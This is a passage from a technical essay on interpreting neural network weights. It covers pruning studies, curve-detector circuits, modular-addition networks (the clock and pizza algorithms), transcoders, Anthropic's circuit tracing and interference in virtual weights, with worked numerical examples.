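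Better pruning methods or automated readers might make the network's size manageable, but pruning would still leave the network in its original basis. It sets some entries of each matrix to zero without changing what the rows and columns stand for. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, deleting half its outgoing weights does not separate the two.

The model that stores three features in two dimensions shows how misleading the result can be. Its weights were:

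| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden unit | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Second hidden unit | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

Suppose we delete the two smallest nonzero weights, both −0.5. The first hidden unit now responds only to feature 1, while features 2 and 3 share the second unit. If each feature is active on 5 per cent of inputs, the average loss rises from 0.0039 to 0.011. Retraining the three remaining weights moves the 0.87s close to 1 and lowers the loss to about 0.005.

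The pruned model is simpler and works almost as well, but it arranges the features differently. In the original, the three features lay 120 degrees apart, and each interfered with the other two. In the pruned model, feature 1 has its own dimension and interferes with neither of the others. Someone who studied only the pruned model would describe the original's first hidden unit as a detector for feature 1, when it responded to all three features.

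The outcome also depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. Rotating all three directions by 45 degrees leaves the original model's outputs unchanged, but its weights become:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden unit | 0.71 | −0.97 | 0.26 |
| Second hidden unit | 0.71 | 0.26 | −0.97 |

The two smallest weights are now the 0.26s. If we delete them, feature 1 is the only feature spread over both units, whereas after the earlier pruning it was the only one with a unit to itself. We have pruned two versions of the same function by the same rule and reached opposite conclusions about feature 1.

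### Do pruned networks have clearer neurons?

A toy model can show that pruning might fail to separate features, but not how often it fails in practice. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) tested pruning on ResNet-50, a large image classifier. They considered whether pruning would make neurons easier to interpret by removing clutter, make them harder to interpret by forcing the network to fit its concepts into fewer weights, or make no difference.

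They used images in which people had labelled every pixel with concepts such as colours, textures, objects and scenes. For each of 2,048 units near the end of the network, they compared the region where the unit was highly active with the region that showed each concept. They divided the area where the two regions overlapped by the total area they covered, and counted the unit as interpretable if the result was above 0.05 for at least one concept.

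Frankle and Bau repeatedly pruned 20 per cent of the remaining weights, reset the rest to their values from early in training, and retrained the network. The number of interpretable units stayed about the same for eight rounds, until only 16.8 per cent of the weights remained. It then began to fall, at about the same point as accuracy. (According to the paper's summary, the decline began later, after more than 90 per cent of the weights had been removed.) Pruning did not make the units more interpretable at any stage.

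This is good evidence against the idea that superfluous weights make neurons hard to understand, but it is limited to one network and one measure. A score of 0.05 requires little overlap, and a unit that passes the test for dogs may also respond to cars, so the measure could miss a neuron that lost one of several meanings. The measure also concerns only activations, so it cannot show whether the weights between the units had become easier to read.

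Frankle and Bau also checked whether the units kept their meanings. After they removed 89 per cent of the weights, nearly 80 per cent of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70 per cent of those still matched the same concept. So only a little over half of the originally interpretable units kept their concept, even though the network was almost as accurate as before.

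This is a problem for anyone using the pruned network to explain the original. Frankle and Bau note that their procedure retrains the network almost from the beginning, which gives it time to learn new representations. They suggest that a shorter retraining from the trained values might preserve more of the old ones, but they did not test this. Adjusting weights without retraining has a milder version of the same problem. In the SparseGPT example, the weight of 0.77 replaces two of the original weights, so we can no longer read from it how strongly the original neuron relied on its first input.

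This objection doesn't apply to Wanda because it leaves the remaining weights unchanged. But researchers who study compressed language models still use other tools to find the models' features. For example, *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) investigates whether sparse autoencoders made for a model can still help interpret it after compression.

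### Small weights and hard tasks

The proposal also assumes that small weights do little. One small weight may have a negligible effect, but a million of them can have a large combined effect. If every weight in a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix is 0.01 and all 1,000 inputs are 1, every output is 10. The matrix makes this input ten times larger, although none of its weights looks important. In a suitable basis, the same matrix has one weight of 10 and 999,999 zeros.

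Some pruning methods allow for such patterns. *ROSE* describes one called OATS, which approximates each weight matrix as the sum of a matrix with many zeros and a low-rank matrix, which acts along only a few directions. The low-rank part can represent the matrix of 0.01s exactly, but then all the entries that pruning was meant to set to zero are nonzero.

Small weights may also matter only for certain inputs. In *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) proposed that small weights contain knowledge that a language model needs for difficult tasks. The name refers to the parts of the genome that do not code for proteins. Biologists once thought these parts were useless, but later found that some of them regulate genes.

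They varied the difficulty of the same task in several ways and measured how far accuracy fell below the intact model's as they removed more weights. In one experiment, they gave Vicuna-7B, an openly available chat model, multiple-choice questions on more than 50 subjects. When the prompt included five solved examples, they could delete up to 14 per cent of the weights without losing accuracy, but they could not delete that many when it included none. On some tasks, removing the smallest 10 to 20 per cent of the weights caused a significant drop in accuracy.

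The pattern also appeared with SparseGPT and Wanda, which helped more on easy tasks than on hard ones. An average over easy tasks can therefore make pruning look safer than it is. Average perplexity can do the same, because weights used only for rare inputs barely affect it.

One of their measures of difficulty is questionable, because they made questions harder by offering four answers instead of two, which also lowers the score a model can get by guessing. Suppose a damaged model can only guess, so its accuracy drops from 70 to 50 per cent with two answers and from 60 to 25 per cent with four. The relative losses are 29 and 58 per cent, so the second is twice as large even though the model has lost all its ability in both cases. Their other experiments, including the one with solved examples, do not have this flaw.

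Yin and colleagues then asked whether further training could repair the damage. They adapted RoBERTa, an older language model, to new tasks in four ways:

- They trained all its weights.
- They kept the small weights at their original values and trained the rest.
- They deleted the small weights and trained the rest.
- They deleted the small weights but let them grow back during training.

The first two methods worked better than the last two. On easier tasks, the researchers could freeze 90 per cent of the small weights without hurting performance. The model needed the original values of these weights but had little need to change them. Yin and colleagues call the damage from deletion irreversible, but their experiment can't support a claim that strong. Adapting a model to one task involves far less data than its original training, so a longer repair might have succeeded.

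These results show that deleting the small weights before studying a network may remove some of what it learned, and that tests on easy tasks would not reveal the loss. They do not show what any of the small weights do.

### Functions created by a mask

If a small subnetwork left after pruning still performs a task well without retraining, that does not prove the original network used this subnetwork for the task. Experiments on untrained networks show why.

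A mask is a list of zeros and ones, one for each weight. Multiplying the weights by the mask sets some to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Zhou and colleagues applied masks to a digit classifier with random weights, which was only about 10 per cent accurate. They trained a copy of the network, noted which of its weights ended up large, and kept only the corresponding weights in the untrained version. Its accuracy rose to nearly 40 per cent. When they favoured large weights that had also kept their original sign, accuracy rose to about 80 per cent.

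These masks contained information from the trained copy. Zhou and colleagues then kept the random weights fixed and trained only the mask, by learning a probability of keeping each weight. The digit classifier reached 95.3 per cent accuracy. When they also adjusted the sizes of the random weights, it reached 98.0 per cent, slightly more than the 97.7 per cent of an ordinary trained network. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the best mask reached 76.5 per cent, compared with 78.3 per cent for trained weights.

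Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, did the same for ImageNet, a collection of photographs that is much harder to classify. They gave each weight a score and kept the 30 per cent with the highest scores in each layer. They used gradient descent to adjust the scores and left the random weights unchanged.

| Network | Weights in use | Accuracy on ImageNet |
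|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-50, random weights with a learned mask | 20.6 million | 73.3% |
| ResNet-34, trained | 21.8 million | 73.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50, trained | 69 million | 78.1% |

The best result came from random weights that all had the same size within a layer and differed only in sign. Weights drawn from a bell curve gave 68.0 per cent.

Deleting connections alone can produce a function. For example, suppose an input x reaches an output through five parallel connections with random weights of 0.6, −0.9, 0.2, −0.3 and 0.5. These add up to 0.1, so the network computes y = 0.1x.

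| Connections kept | Sum | Function |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.1 | y = 0.1x |
| 0.6, 0.2, −0.3, 0.5 | 1 | y = x |
| −0.9, 0.2, −0.3 | −1 | y = −x |

One mask makes the network copy its input, and another makes it reverse the input's sign. Both masks keep only connections from the original network, but the full network did neither.

Larger networks contain far more subnetworks. There are about 10²⁹⁹ ways to keep 500 of 1,000 weights. Ramanujan and colleagues argue that if each subnetwork has a tiny probability q of performing well, the probability that all S subnetworks fail is roughly (1 − q)^S, which approaches zero as S grows. This is an intuition, not a proof, because subnetworks that share weights do not succeed or fail independently. The argument fits their finding that masks worked best when they kept 30 to 70 per cent of the weights, where the number of possible subnetworks is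 largest.

*Slot Machines* (2021) uses the name "strong lottery ticket conjecture" for the general claim that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that performs as well as a trained network with the same number of weights. The original hypothesis is weaker because its winning tickets still need training.

In these experiments, the random network had no mechanism for recognising photographs before the researchers searched for a mask. The information about photographs came from the search, which used the same labelled examples that would otherwise have trained the weights. A mask for 20 million weights can hold a lot of information, even though each entry is only a zero or a one.

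A trained network does contain mechanisms, and some masks presumably preserve them. The risk that pruning creates a new solution instead depends partly on how researchers chose the mask. Wanda removes weights by a fixed rule that doesn't use the answers to a task, so there is little room for a new solution to form. The risk is much greater when researchers search for the mask that scores best on one narrow task, which is also a concern for circuits that they extract from weight-sparse models.

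Researchers can check whether a subnetwork reflects what the trained network computes by running the same search on a network with random weights. If the search finds an equally small subnetwork that performs equally well, good performance is only weak evidence about the trained network. Researchers can also test whether the subnetwork makes the same mistakes as the original network on new inputs, and whether its internal activations match.

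### What pruning can establish

Pruning shows how many weights a network can lose while keeping its performance on a particular test. Han and colleagues showed that AlexNet can keep its accuracy on ImageNet with about 6.7 million weights if the remaining weights are retrained. Wanda's result for LLaMA-2-70B is more direct because the remaining weights kept their original values. With half of its weights removed, the model nearly matched the full version on seven tasks. But a network may still use a weight it can do without, for example if another weight does the same job.

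Deleting weights can also help locate a behaviour, especially when the deletion damages one ability and leaves the others intact. For example, Eichin and colleagues zeroed a small set of weights in Pythia, and the model lost its memorised passages but little else.

Sometimes the pattern of surviving weights is informative alone. When Han and colleagues plotted the first layer of their pruned digit classifier, they saw 28 bands, one for each row of pixels in the image. Most of the surviving weights came from pixels near the centre, where people had written the digits. This pattern is easy to understand because the inputs are pixels. It shows where in the image the network gets its information, but to find out how a neuron uses those pixels to tell a 3 from an 8, we would still have to work through the values of its remaining weights.

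## Has anyone worked out what the weights of a trained network do?

Researchers have explained a few small networks, and small parts of larger ones, well enough to replace what the network learned with their own weights or formulas and get nearly the same behaviour. The best-known examples are a family of neurons that detects curves in photographs and a one-layer transformer that adds numbers.

### Curve detectors

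Researchers often display the weights in an image classifier's first layer, which connect to pixels. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) write that they know of nobody who had found meaningful algorithms in the weights between hidden layers before Circuits, a series of articles in the online journal Distill. They first find out what the neurons at both ends of a weight respond to. They do this with feature visualisation, which generates an image that excites a neuron as strongly as possible.

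The approach worked especially well on ten neurons in InceptionV1, the classifier with the cat-and-car neuron. Each responds to curves at one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. They receive much of their input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. A 5-by-5 grid of weights connects each of these simpler detectors to each of the ten neurons, with one weight for each position in a small window of the image.

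Olah and colleagues found that when the two neurons prefer similar orientations, the positive weights in the grid trace out a curve, and the weights around it are negative or close to zero. The later neuron therefore responds most when the earlier neuron detects short pieces of curve all along a longer one. When the two prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. In this case, we can say what a single weight does. A positive weight in one corner of the grid makes the later neuron more active when there is a piece of curve in that corner of the window.

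Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, tested whether these ten neurons detect curves. One researcher sorted over 800 images by hand without seeing a neuron's activations, and his labels matched those activations well. The team also drew artificial curves, some of which raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. They had expected to spend a week on the ten neurons but spent months.

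Most of the same researchers then wrote the weights of a curve-detecting network by hand, using the algorithm they had read from InceptionV1 (*Curve Circuits*, 2021). The hand-written neurons responded much like the learned ones across a range of sizes and orientations, though they handled colour and texture less well.

This explanation relies mainly on the largest weights. Olah and colleagues say they don't understand what many of the smaller weights do, and Voss and colleagues don't know how much these matter. The hand-written network is good evidence that basic curve detection can work without them, but the smaller weights could still give the learned neurons a rare second function.

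Connections that run through several layers are harder to interpret. Voss and colleagues study them with virtual weights that ignore the nonlinearities, but they warn that these can mislead. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 detects boundaries between fine and coarse patterns by combining two detectors, one for each side the fine pattern can be on. An earlier neuron that responds to fine patterns excites one detector and inhibits the other, so multiplying the weights gives 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0, as if the earlier neuron had no influence. In the real network the effects do not cancel, because the ReLU sets the inhibited detector's output to zero and passes on the excited detector's output.

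### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues tried to explain an entire network. They trained a transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, so the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. The transformer had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and about 227,000 parameters. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those pairs, but it took about 10,000 passes through the training data to get nearly all the other pairs right. This delayed improvement is called grokking.

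The trained network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds their angles. If there are p numbers, the number a has the angle 2πka/p, where the frequency k sets how far apart consecutive numbers are. The calculation has three steps:

1. The embedding matrix converts a and b into the cosines and sines of their angles, α and β.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the total angle:

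   cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

   sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β.
3. The output matrices give each candidate answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is highest when c is correct.

For example, if p = 5, k = 1, a = 2 and b = 4, consecutive numbers are 72 degrees apart, so 2 is at 144 degrees and 4 is at 288. Their cosines and sines are (−0.81, 0.59) and (0.31, −0.95). Step 2 combines these into (0.31, 0.95), the point at 432 degrees, which is the same position as 72 degrees. Each candidate's score is the dot product of this point and the candidate's position.

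| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | (1, 0) | (0.31, 0.95) | (−0.81, 0.59) | (−0.81, −0.59) | (0.31, −0.95) |
| Score | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 |

The highest score belongs to 1, which is the remainder when we divide 6 by 5.

With 113 numbers on a single circle, the correct answer would score 1, only slightly higher than its neighbours at 0.998. The network used five circles, one for each of the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up their scores. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6, because numbers that are neighbours on one circle are usually far apart on the others.

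No single weight adds angles or stores a position on a circle. The embedding matrix has 128 weights for each number, and any one of them may mix sines and cosines of several frequencies. Nanda and colleagues saw the pattern only when they applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves. After the transform, the embedding matrix was close to zero except at six frequencies, and the later layers made significant use of only five. The combined matrix from the neurons to the logits has nearly 58,000 entries, but ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced it almost exactly.

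Single neurons were easier to describe than single weights. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with one frequency accounted for more than 85 per cent of the variation in the neuron's activation.

Nanda and colleagues then tested their account by removing parts of the network. If the account is right, removing the parts it leaves out should do the network little harm, while removing the parts it relies on should ruin the network's performance.

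| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the activations of the 433 neurons with formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

Giving every number the same probability would give a loss of 4.73, so without the ten directions the network did worse than guessing. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, which suggests the rest was mostly noise.

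Nanda and colleagues also found that the network was coming to depend on the circles long before its answers to new pairs improved. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the loss stayed flat on both the training pairs and the others. But when they removed the five frequencies from the outputs, the loss on the training pairs rose steadily over this period.

The account of the neurons is less complete. The researchers fitted their formulas to the activations, which shows what the neurons compute but not how their incoming weights and a ReLU produce the product of two cosines. Later researchers disagreed about this part of the network.

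### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found that some used another method. They call the method of adding angles the clock and the new one the pizza. A pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but it averages the positions of the two being added, which gives a point inside the circle. For 2 and 4 in the example with five numbers, the midpoint is at 216 degrees, and doubling that gives 432 degrees, the same total as before.

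The clock has to multiply cosines and sines, whereas the pizza needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs. The doubling relies on the fact that |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. The resulting score is

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The second factor is the clock's score. The first is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. On a twelve-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. Networks make up for this weakness by using several circles. A pizza network's accuracy was 32.8 per cent when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle and 91.4 per cent when they kept three.

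When the researchers isolated a circle in that network, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs, while the clock formula explained 75 per cent. The network's attention was fixed, so every token received the same share. As Zhong and colleagues gradually restored ordinary attention in other networks, they saw a sharp change from pizzas to clocks. Only 34 per cent of their one-layer transformers used circles. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for future study. Even for a simple task and a tiny network, the explanation of one trained network may not apply to another.

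*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) plays down the difference between clocks and pizzas, arguing that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us identify a whole number below 15, for example, from its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. If the remainders are 2 and 3, the number must be 8. Similarly, each frequency in the network gives high scores to a set of evenly spaced answers, and only the correct answer scores high at every frequency.

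Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and dispute that the clock occurs in practice. They grouped neurons by frequency and examined the sums that enter each group before the ReLU, both in hundreds of their own networks and in a clock and a pizza that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both published networks, the sums formed a flat disc, as expected if the network had averaged the two positions. If attention had already added the angles, the sums would have formed a circle.

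Researchers disagree about what happens in the middle of the network. The circles in the embeddings are well established where they occur, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies that report circular structure. The two types of network also behave differently. Zhong and colleagues measured how similarly the outputs respond to small changes in the two inputs, and found a similarity of 99 per cent for their typical pizza network and 33 per cent for their typical clock network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues make a good case that both types average positions before the neurons, but networks can share the same geometry at one stage and still differ in the rest of the computation.

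### A basis for multiplication

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studies a one-layer transformer that multiplies modulo 113 and finds that it uses exponents to turn multiplication into addition. Networks that multiply modulo a prime had seemed harder to explain because the usual Fourier transform showed many frequencies instead of a few, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. According to the paper, researchers who used that transform were working in the wrong basis.

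For example, the powers of 2 modulo 5, starting with 2⁰, are 1, 2, 4 and 3, and then they repeat. To multiply 4 by 3, we add their exponents, 2 and 3, to get 5. Since the powers repeat every four steps, 2⁵ is the same as 2¹, so the answer is 2. This is correct because 4 × 3 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.

When the researchers use a version of the Fourier transform that follows the order of the exponents, the embedding matrix becomes sparse and the neurons fall into clear groups by frequency. The weights had looked disorganised because the researchers had listed the numbers in their usual order.

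### Reading weights through the vocabulary

Some methods read weights without running the network on any examples. One takes the dot product of an MLP neuron's outgoing weights and a token's vector, both of which lie in the residual stream. The result measures how strongly the neuron directly raises or lowers that token's score. For example, if a neuron's outgoing weights are (2, −1) and the vectors for "cat" and "dog" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each unit of activation raises the score of "cat" by 2 and lowers that of "dog" by 1. The neuron's effects through later layers may differ.

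In *Can We Statically Locate Knowledge in Large Language Models?*, Armengol-Estapé, Li and colleagues (2024) credit Geva, Dar and their colleagues with developing this approach, which Dar's group extended to all of a transformer's weight matrices. Armengol-Estapé's group used it to search a model's weights for specific knowledge. To find where the model stores the names of company bosses, they compared the vector for "CEO" with the incoming weights of every MLP neuron. They then set the closest matches to zero and asked the model who runs various companies, with questions about capital cities as a control. The table shows accuracy after they zeroed the incoming weights of 2 per cent of the neurons.

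| Model | CEO questions, closest matches removed | CEO questions, random weights removed | Capital cities, closest matches removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 7% | 87% | 100% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 14% | 76% | 71% |
| Bloom-176B | 15% | 87% | 99% |

The deletions had a specific effect in OPT-6.7B and Bloom-176B but less so in GPT-NeoX-20B, where they also damaged answers about capitals. Finding relevant weights in a model with 176 billion parameters, without running it, is impressive. But the test does not show how the model gets from the name of a company to the name of a person.

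### Layers designed for analysis

Another approach is to change the network so that its weights are easier to analyse. The nonlinearity in an MLP makes it hard to predict from the weights alone how inputs will interact. A bilinear MLP has no ReLU and multiplies two weighted sums instead:

output = (w · x) × (v · x).

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). Its output is x₁x₂, which we can rewrite as

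x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

The neuron's output is high when the inputs have the same sign and low when they have opposite signs. We can tell this from the weights without trying any examples. Eigendecomposition, a standard method in linear algebra, finds similar sums of squares for layers with many inputs.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, applied this method to toy tasks, image classifiers and language models. They report that a few interpretable directions often capture much of the structure in the weights, and that bilinear layers perform competitively with ordinary ones. An earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), found that weight decay and noise during training made the directions clearer. It contrasts the method with tools that depend on a dataset, such as sparse autoencoders, and with transcoders,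 which bypass the MLP's own weights. The main drawback is that the analysis is exact only for bilinear layers, so it does not explain existing ReLU networks.

### Known tasks and small networks

The most complete explanations are of small networks that perform a task with a known mathematical solution. Nanda and colleagues could look for waves because sines and cosines naturally describe addition on a circle. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes that Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition and extends the approach to other group operations. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that some other modular operations have no known formula of this kind, which makes exact analysis much harder.

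InceptionV1 is larger, and nobody has a formula for recognising photographs. But the Circuits researchers concentrated on ten neurons that detect curves, which people can easily recognise. Searching a language model's weights for "CEO" works on a much larger scale because the labels come from the vocabulary, but it explains much less of the computation.

Large language models also do arithmetic, but understanding a one-layer transformer does not show how they do it. According to *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024), existing work did not yet fully explain how transformers and large language models do modular addition. Nanda and colleagues say that even their small network took a lot of manual work to study, and that studying larger ones will probably require automation. For most of what a language model does, such as choosing the next word in a conversation, researchers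 also have no formula they could use to decide which basis to try.

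## Can the weights be read once the network's features are known?

When researchers have no formula to suggest a basis, they can train a second network to search the original network's activations for features that could serve as one. They then multiply matrices to calculate how strongly each feature affects the others. If the features at both ends of a connection have clear meanings, the connection may have one too.

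### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder turns a vector of activations x into a much longer list of feature activations z, then tries to rebuild x from that list:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x′ = W_dec z + b_dec.

It trains on the loss

‖x − x′‖² + λ × (sum of the values in z).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, so only a few of the thousands of features are active at once. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. The language model's own weights stay frozen.

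Each feature has two vectors. The encoder vector, a row of W_enc, determines which inputs activate the feature. The feature adds its decoder vector, a column of W_dec, to the output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the usual way to label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

A transcoder has the same design and penalty, but it takes the input of an MLP layer and is trained to reproduce that layer's output. The first term of its loss is therefore ‖MLP(x) − x′‖². Unlike an autoencoder, which describes the activations at one point in the network, a transcoder approximates a step of the computation and can replace the MLP.

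*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains why this difference matters for reading weights. Suppose autoencoders find a feature for Polish surnames before an MLP layer and another feature after it. An experiment on one text might show that the first activates the second. But the first affects the second through many nonlinear neurons, so the strength of the connection changes from text to text. The experiment doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the second feature.

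If both features belong to transcoders in different layers, the direct effect of the earlier one on the later one is

contribution = activation of the earlier feature × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector).

The virtual weight between two features is the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector. It is the same for every input, and only the earlier feature's activation depends on the text. For example, if the decoder vector is (1, 2) and the encoder vector is (0.5, 1), the virtual weight is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. If the earlier feature's activation is 3, it adds 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 to the later feature's value before the ReLU is applied.

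The same calculation works with a token's embedding in place of the decoder vector. Dunefsky and colleagues found that the highest-scoring tokens for one GPT-2 feature were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". This let them guess from the weights alone that the feature responds to European surnames, mostly Polish ones.

They also tested whether transcoder features are as easy to understand as autoencoder features. They took 50 random features of each kind from one layer of a Pythia model, shuffled them, and judged each one without knowing which kind it was. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features.

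### Why Anthropic traced single prompts

With transcoders in every layer, researchers could in principle list all the virtual weights and read them as a general description of the network. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic could have done this in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), but they mostly studied one prompt at a time.

"Circuit Tracing" (Ameisen et al., 2025) used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The researchers trained dictionaries of features for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest dictionary had 30 million features. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, in which the strength of each connection is a feature's activation multiplied by its weight to another feature. They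 then removed the parts of the graph that had little influence on the output.

One prompt was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". In the graph, features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features that promote each word's first letter, and these features activate others that promote "DAG". The publicly available program *circuit-tracer* draws such graphs for other models that have transcoders.

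Virtual weights were harder to read, mainly because of interference. Every feature writes to the same residual stream, so nearly every pair of features has some virtual weight. With 30 million features, there are about 450 trillion pairs. Two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them. Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, and many of them connected it to features with no clear relation to games. An attribution graph avoids most of this interference because it includes only features that are active on the prompt.

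Ameisen and colleagues also checked how often features were active together in about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the largest one-millionth of positive weights, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. They consider this only suggestive, because a larger sample might contain texts in which those connections matter.

Virtual weights are also incomplete, because much of the influence between features passes through attention heads, which move different information on different inputs. Attribution graphs include this influence but treat each head's attention as given. When the model predicts "Sally" after a second mention of "Aunt", the graph shows that "Sally" appeared earlier in the text, but not that the model attended to "Sally" because it followed "Aunt".

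To reduce the interference, Ameisen and colleagues adjusted each virtual weight V for how often its two features are active together:

adjusted weight = V × (average of aᵢaⱼ) ÷ (average of aⱼ),

where aᵢ is the activation of the earlier feature and aⱼ that of the later one. They call the result the target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA. If two features never coincide, their adjusted weight is zero, however large V is. More of the game feature's strongest connections made sense after this adjustment.

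However, some tiny virtual weights became important only because their features often activate together. *Circuit Insights* (2025) objects that the measure then depends on the choice of dataset and is no longer a reliable reading of the weights. The measure also misses inhibition. If one feature always prevents another from activating, the two never activate together, so the adjusted weight is zero even though the connection works perfectly.

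Ameisen and colleagues had more success when they limited the analysis to one subject. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 features were prominent on two-digit addition, and most of the virtual weights between them were interpretable. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 connected to features that promote answers ending in 5. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) applies cross-layer transcoders to image models and proposes reading general circuits directly from the transcoders' weights.

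### Interference in toy models

The triangle of three features in two dimensions shows where interference weights come from. Multiplying its matrix W by its own transpose gives the virtual weights from each input feature to each output:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Feature 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Feature 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The 1s copy each feature to its own output, and the −0.5s are interference. If we could delete the −0.5 weight from feature 2 to output 1, output 1 would be 1 instead of 0.5 when both features are active. But the nine virtual weights come from only six numbers in W, so we cannot change that weight in the original model without changing others.

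In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah and colleagues trained two larger versions to copy 100 features through 20 dimensions, starting from different random values. The useful virtual weights were clearly positive in both models, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. One could therefore tell useful weights from interference weights by comparing the two models.

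They then replaced copying with a more complicated set of connections, squeezing 128 features into 16 dimensions. Useful and interference weights now overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them. They had seen the same overlap in a language model's feature for base64, a way of writing data as text.

Olah and colleagues discuss two definitions of interference. One is the difference between a virtual weight and the value it would have if the features did not have to share dimensions. The other counts a weight as interference if removing it does not raise the loss. Applying either definition to every connection in a large model would take too much computation. They present the note as preliminary work and say they have low confidence in all its claims.

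### 331 million virtual weights

Turner, Wu and Batson chose a language model small enough for the second definition. It is the one-layer transformer described in the Transformer Circuits Thread, whose largest direct connection from "IN" leads to "utions". The model has four attention heads, 1,024 neurons and about 2.9 million parameters. Because it has no biases or normalisation layers, the connections between its parts are exact products of its matrices.

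They trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to replace the MLP, then calculated all the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits. The 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions together make 5,120 possible inputs.

| Virtual weights | Number |
|---|---|
| Inputs to logits | 21 million |
| Inputs to features | 21 million |
| Features to logits | 17 million |
| Inputs to logits through four attention heads | 84 million |
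| Inputs to features through four attention heads | 84 million |
| Pairs of inputs that determine attention in four heads | 105 million |
| Total | 331 million |

The expanded model gives the same outputs as the original if it includes the transcoder's error. It has more than 100 times as many weights, but people can at least try to interpret the two things each weight connects.

Turner and colleagues scored these weights in two ways. *Effectiveness* estimates how much a weight changes the model's predictions, measured as the KL divergence between the predictions with and without it. For a weight w that leads to a token's logit, the formula is

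effectiveness = ½ × w² × average of s²p(1 − p),

where s is the activation at the start of the connection and p is the probability the model gives to the token. It is a descendant of the curvature scores used in pruning. Suppose s is 1 in two cases. A weight of 0.5 to a token with a probability of 0.5 has an effectiveness of about 0.03. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of 0.00005, so the larger weight is some 600 times less effective.

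*Helpfulness* is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed. If removing a weight lowers the loss, its helpfulness is negative and the weight is harmful. For a weight to a logit, the change on a single prediction is

change in loss = ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw if the token comes next,

and the same without the final sw if it does not.

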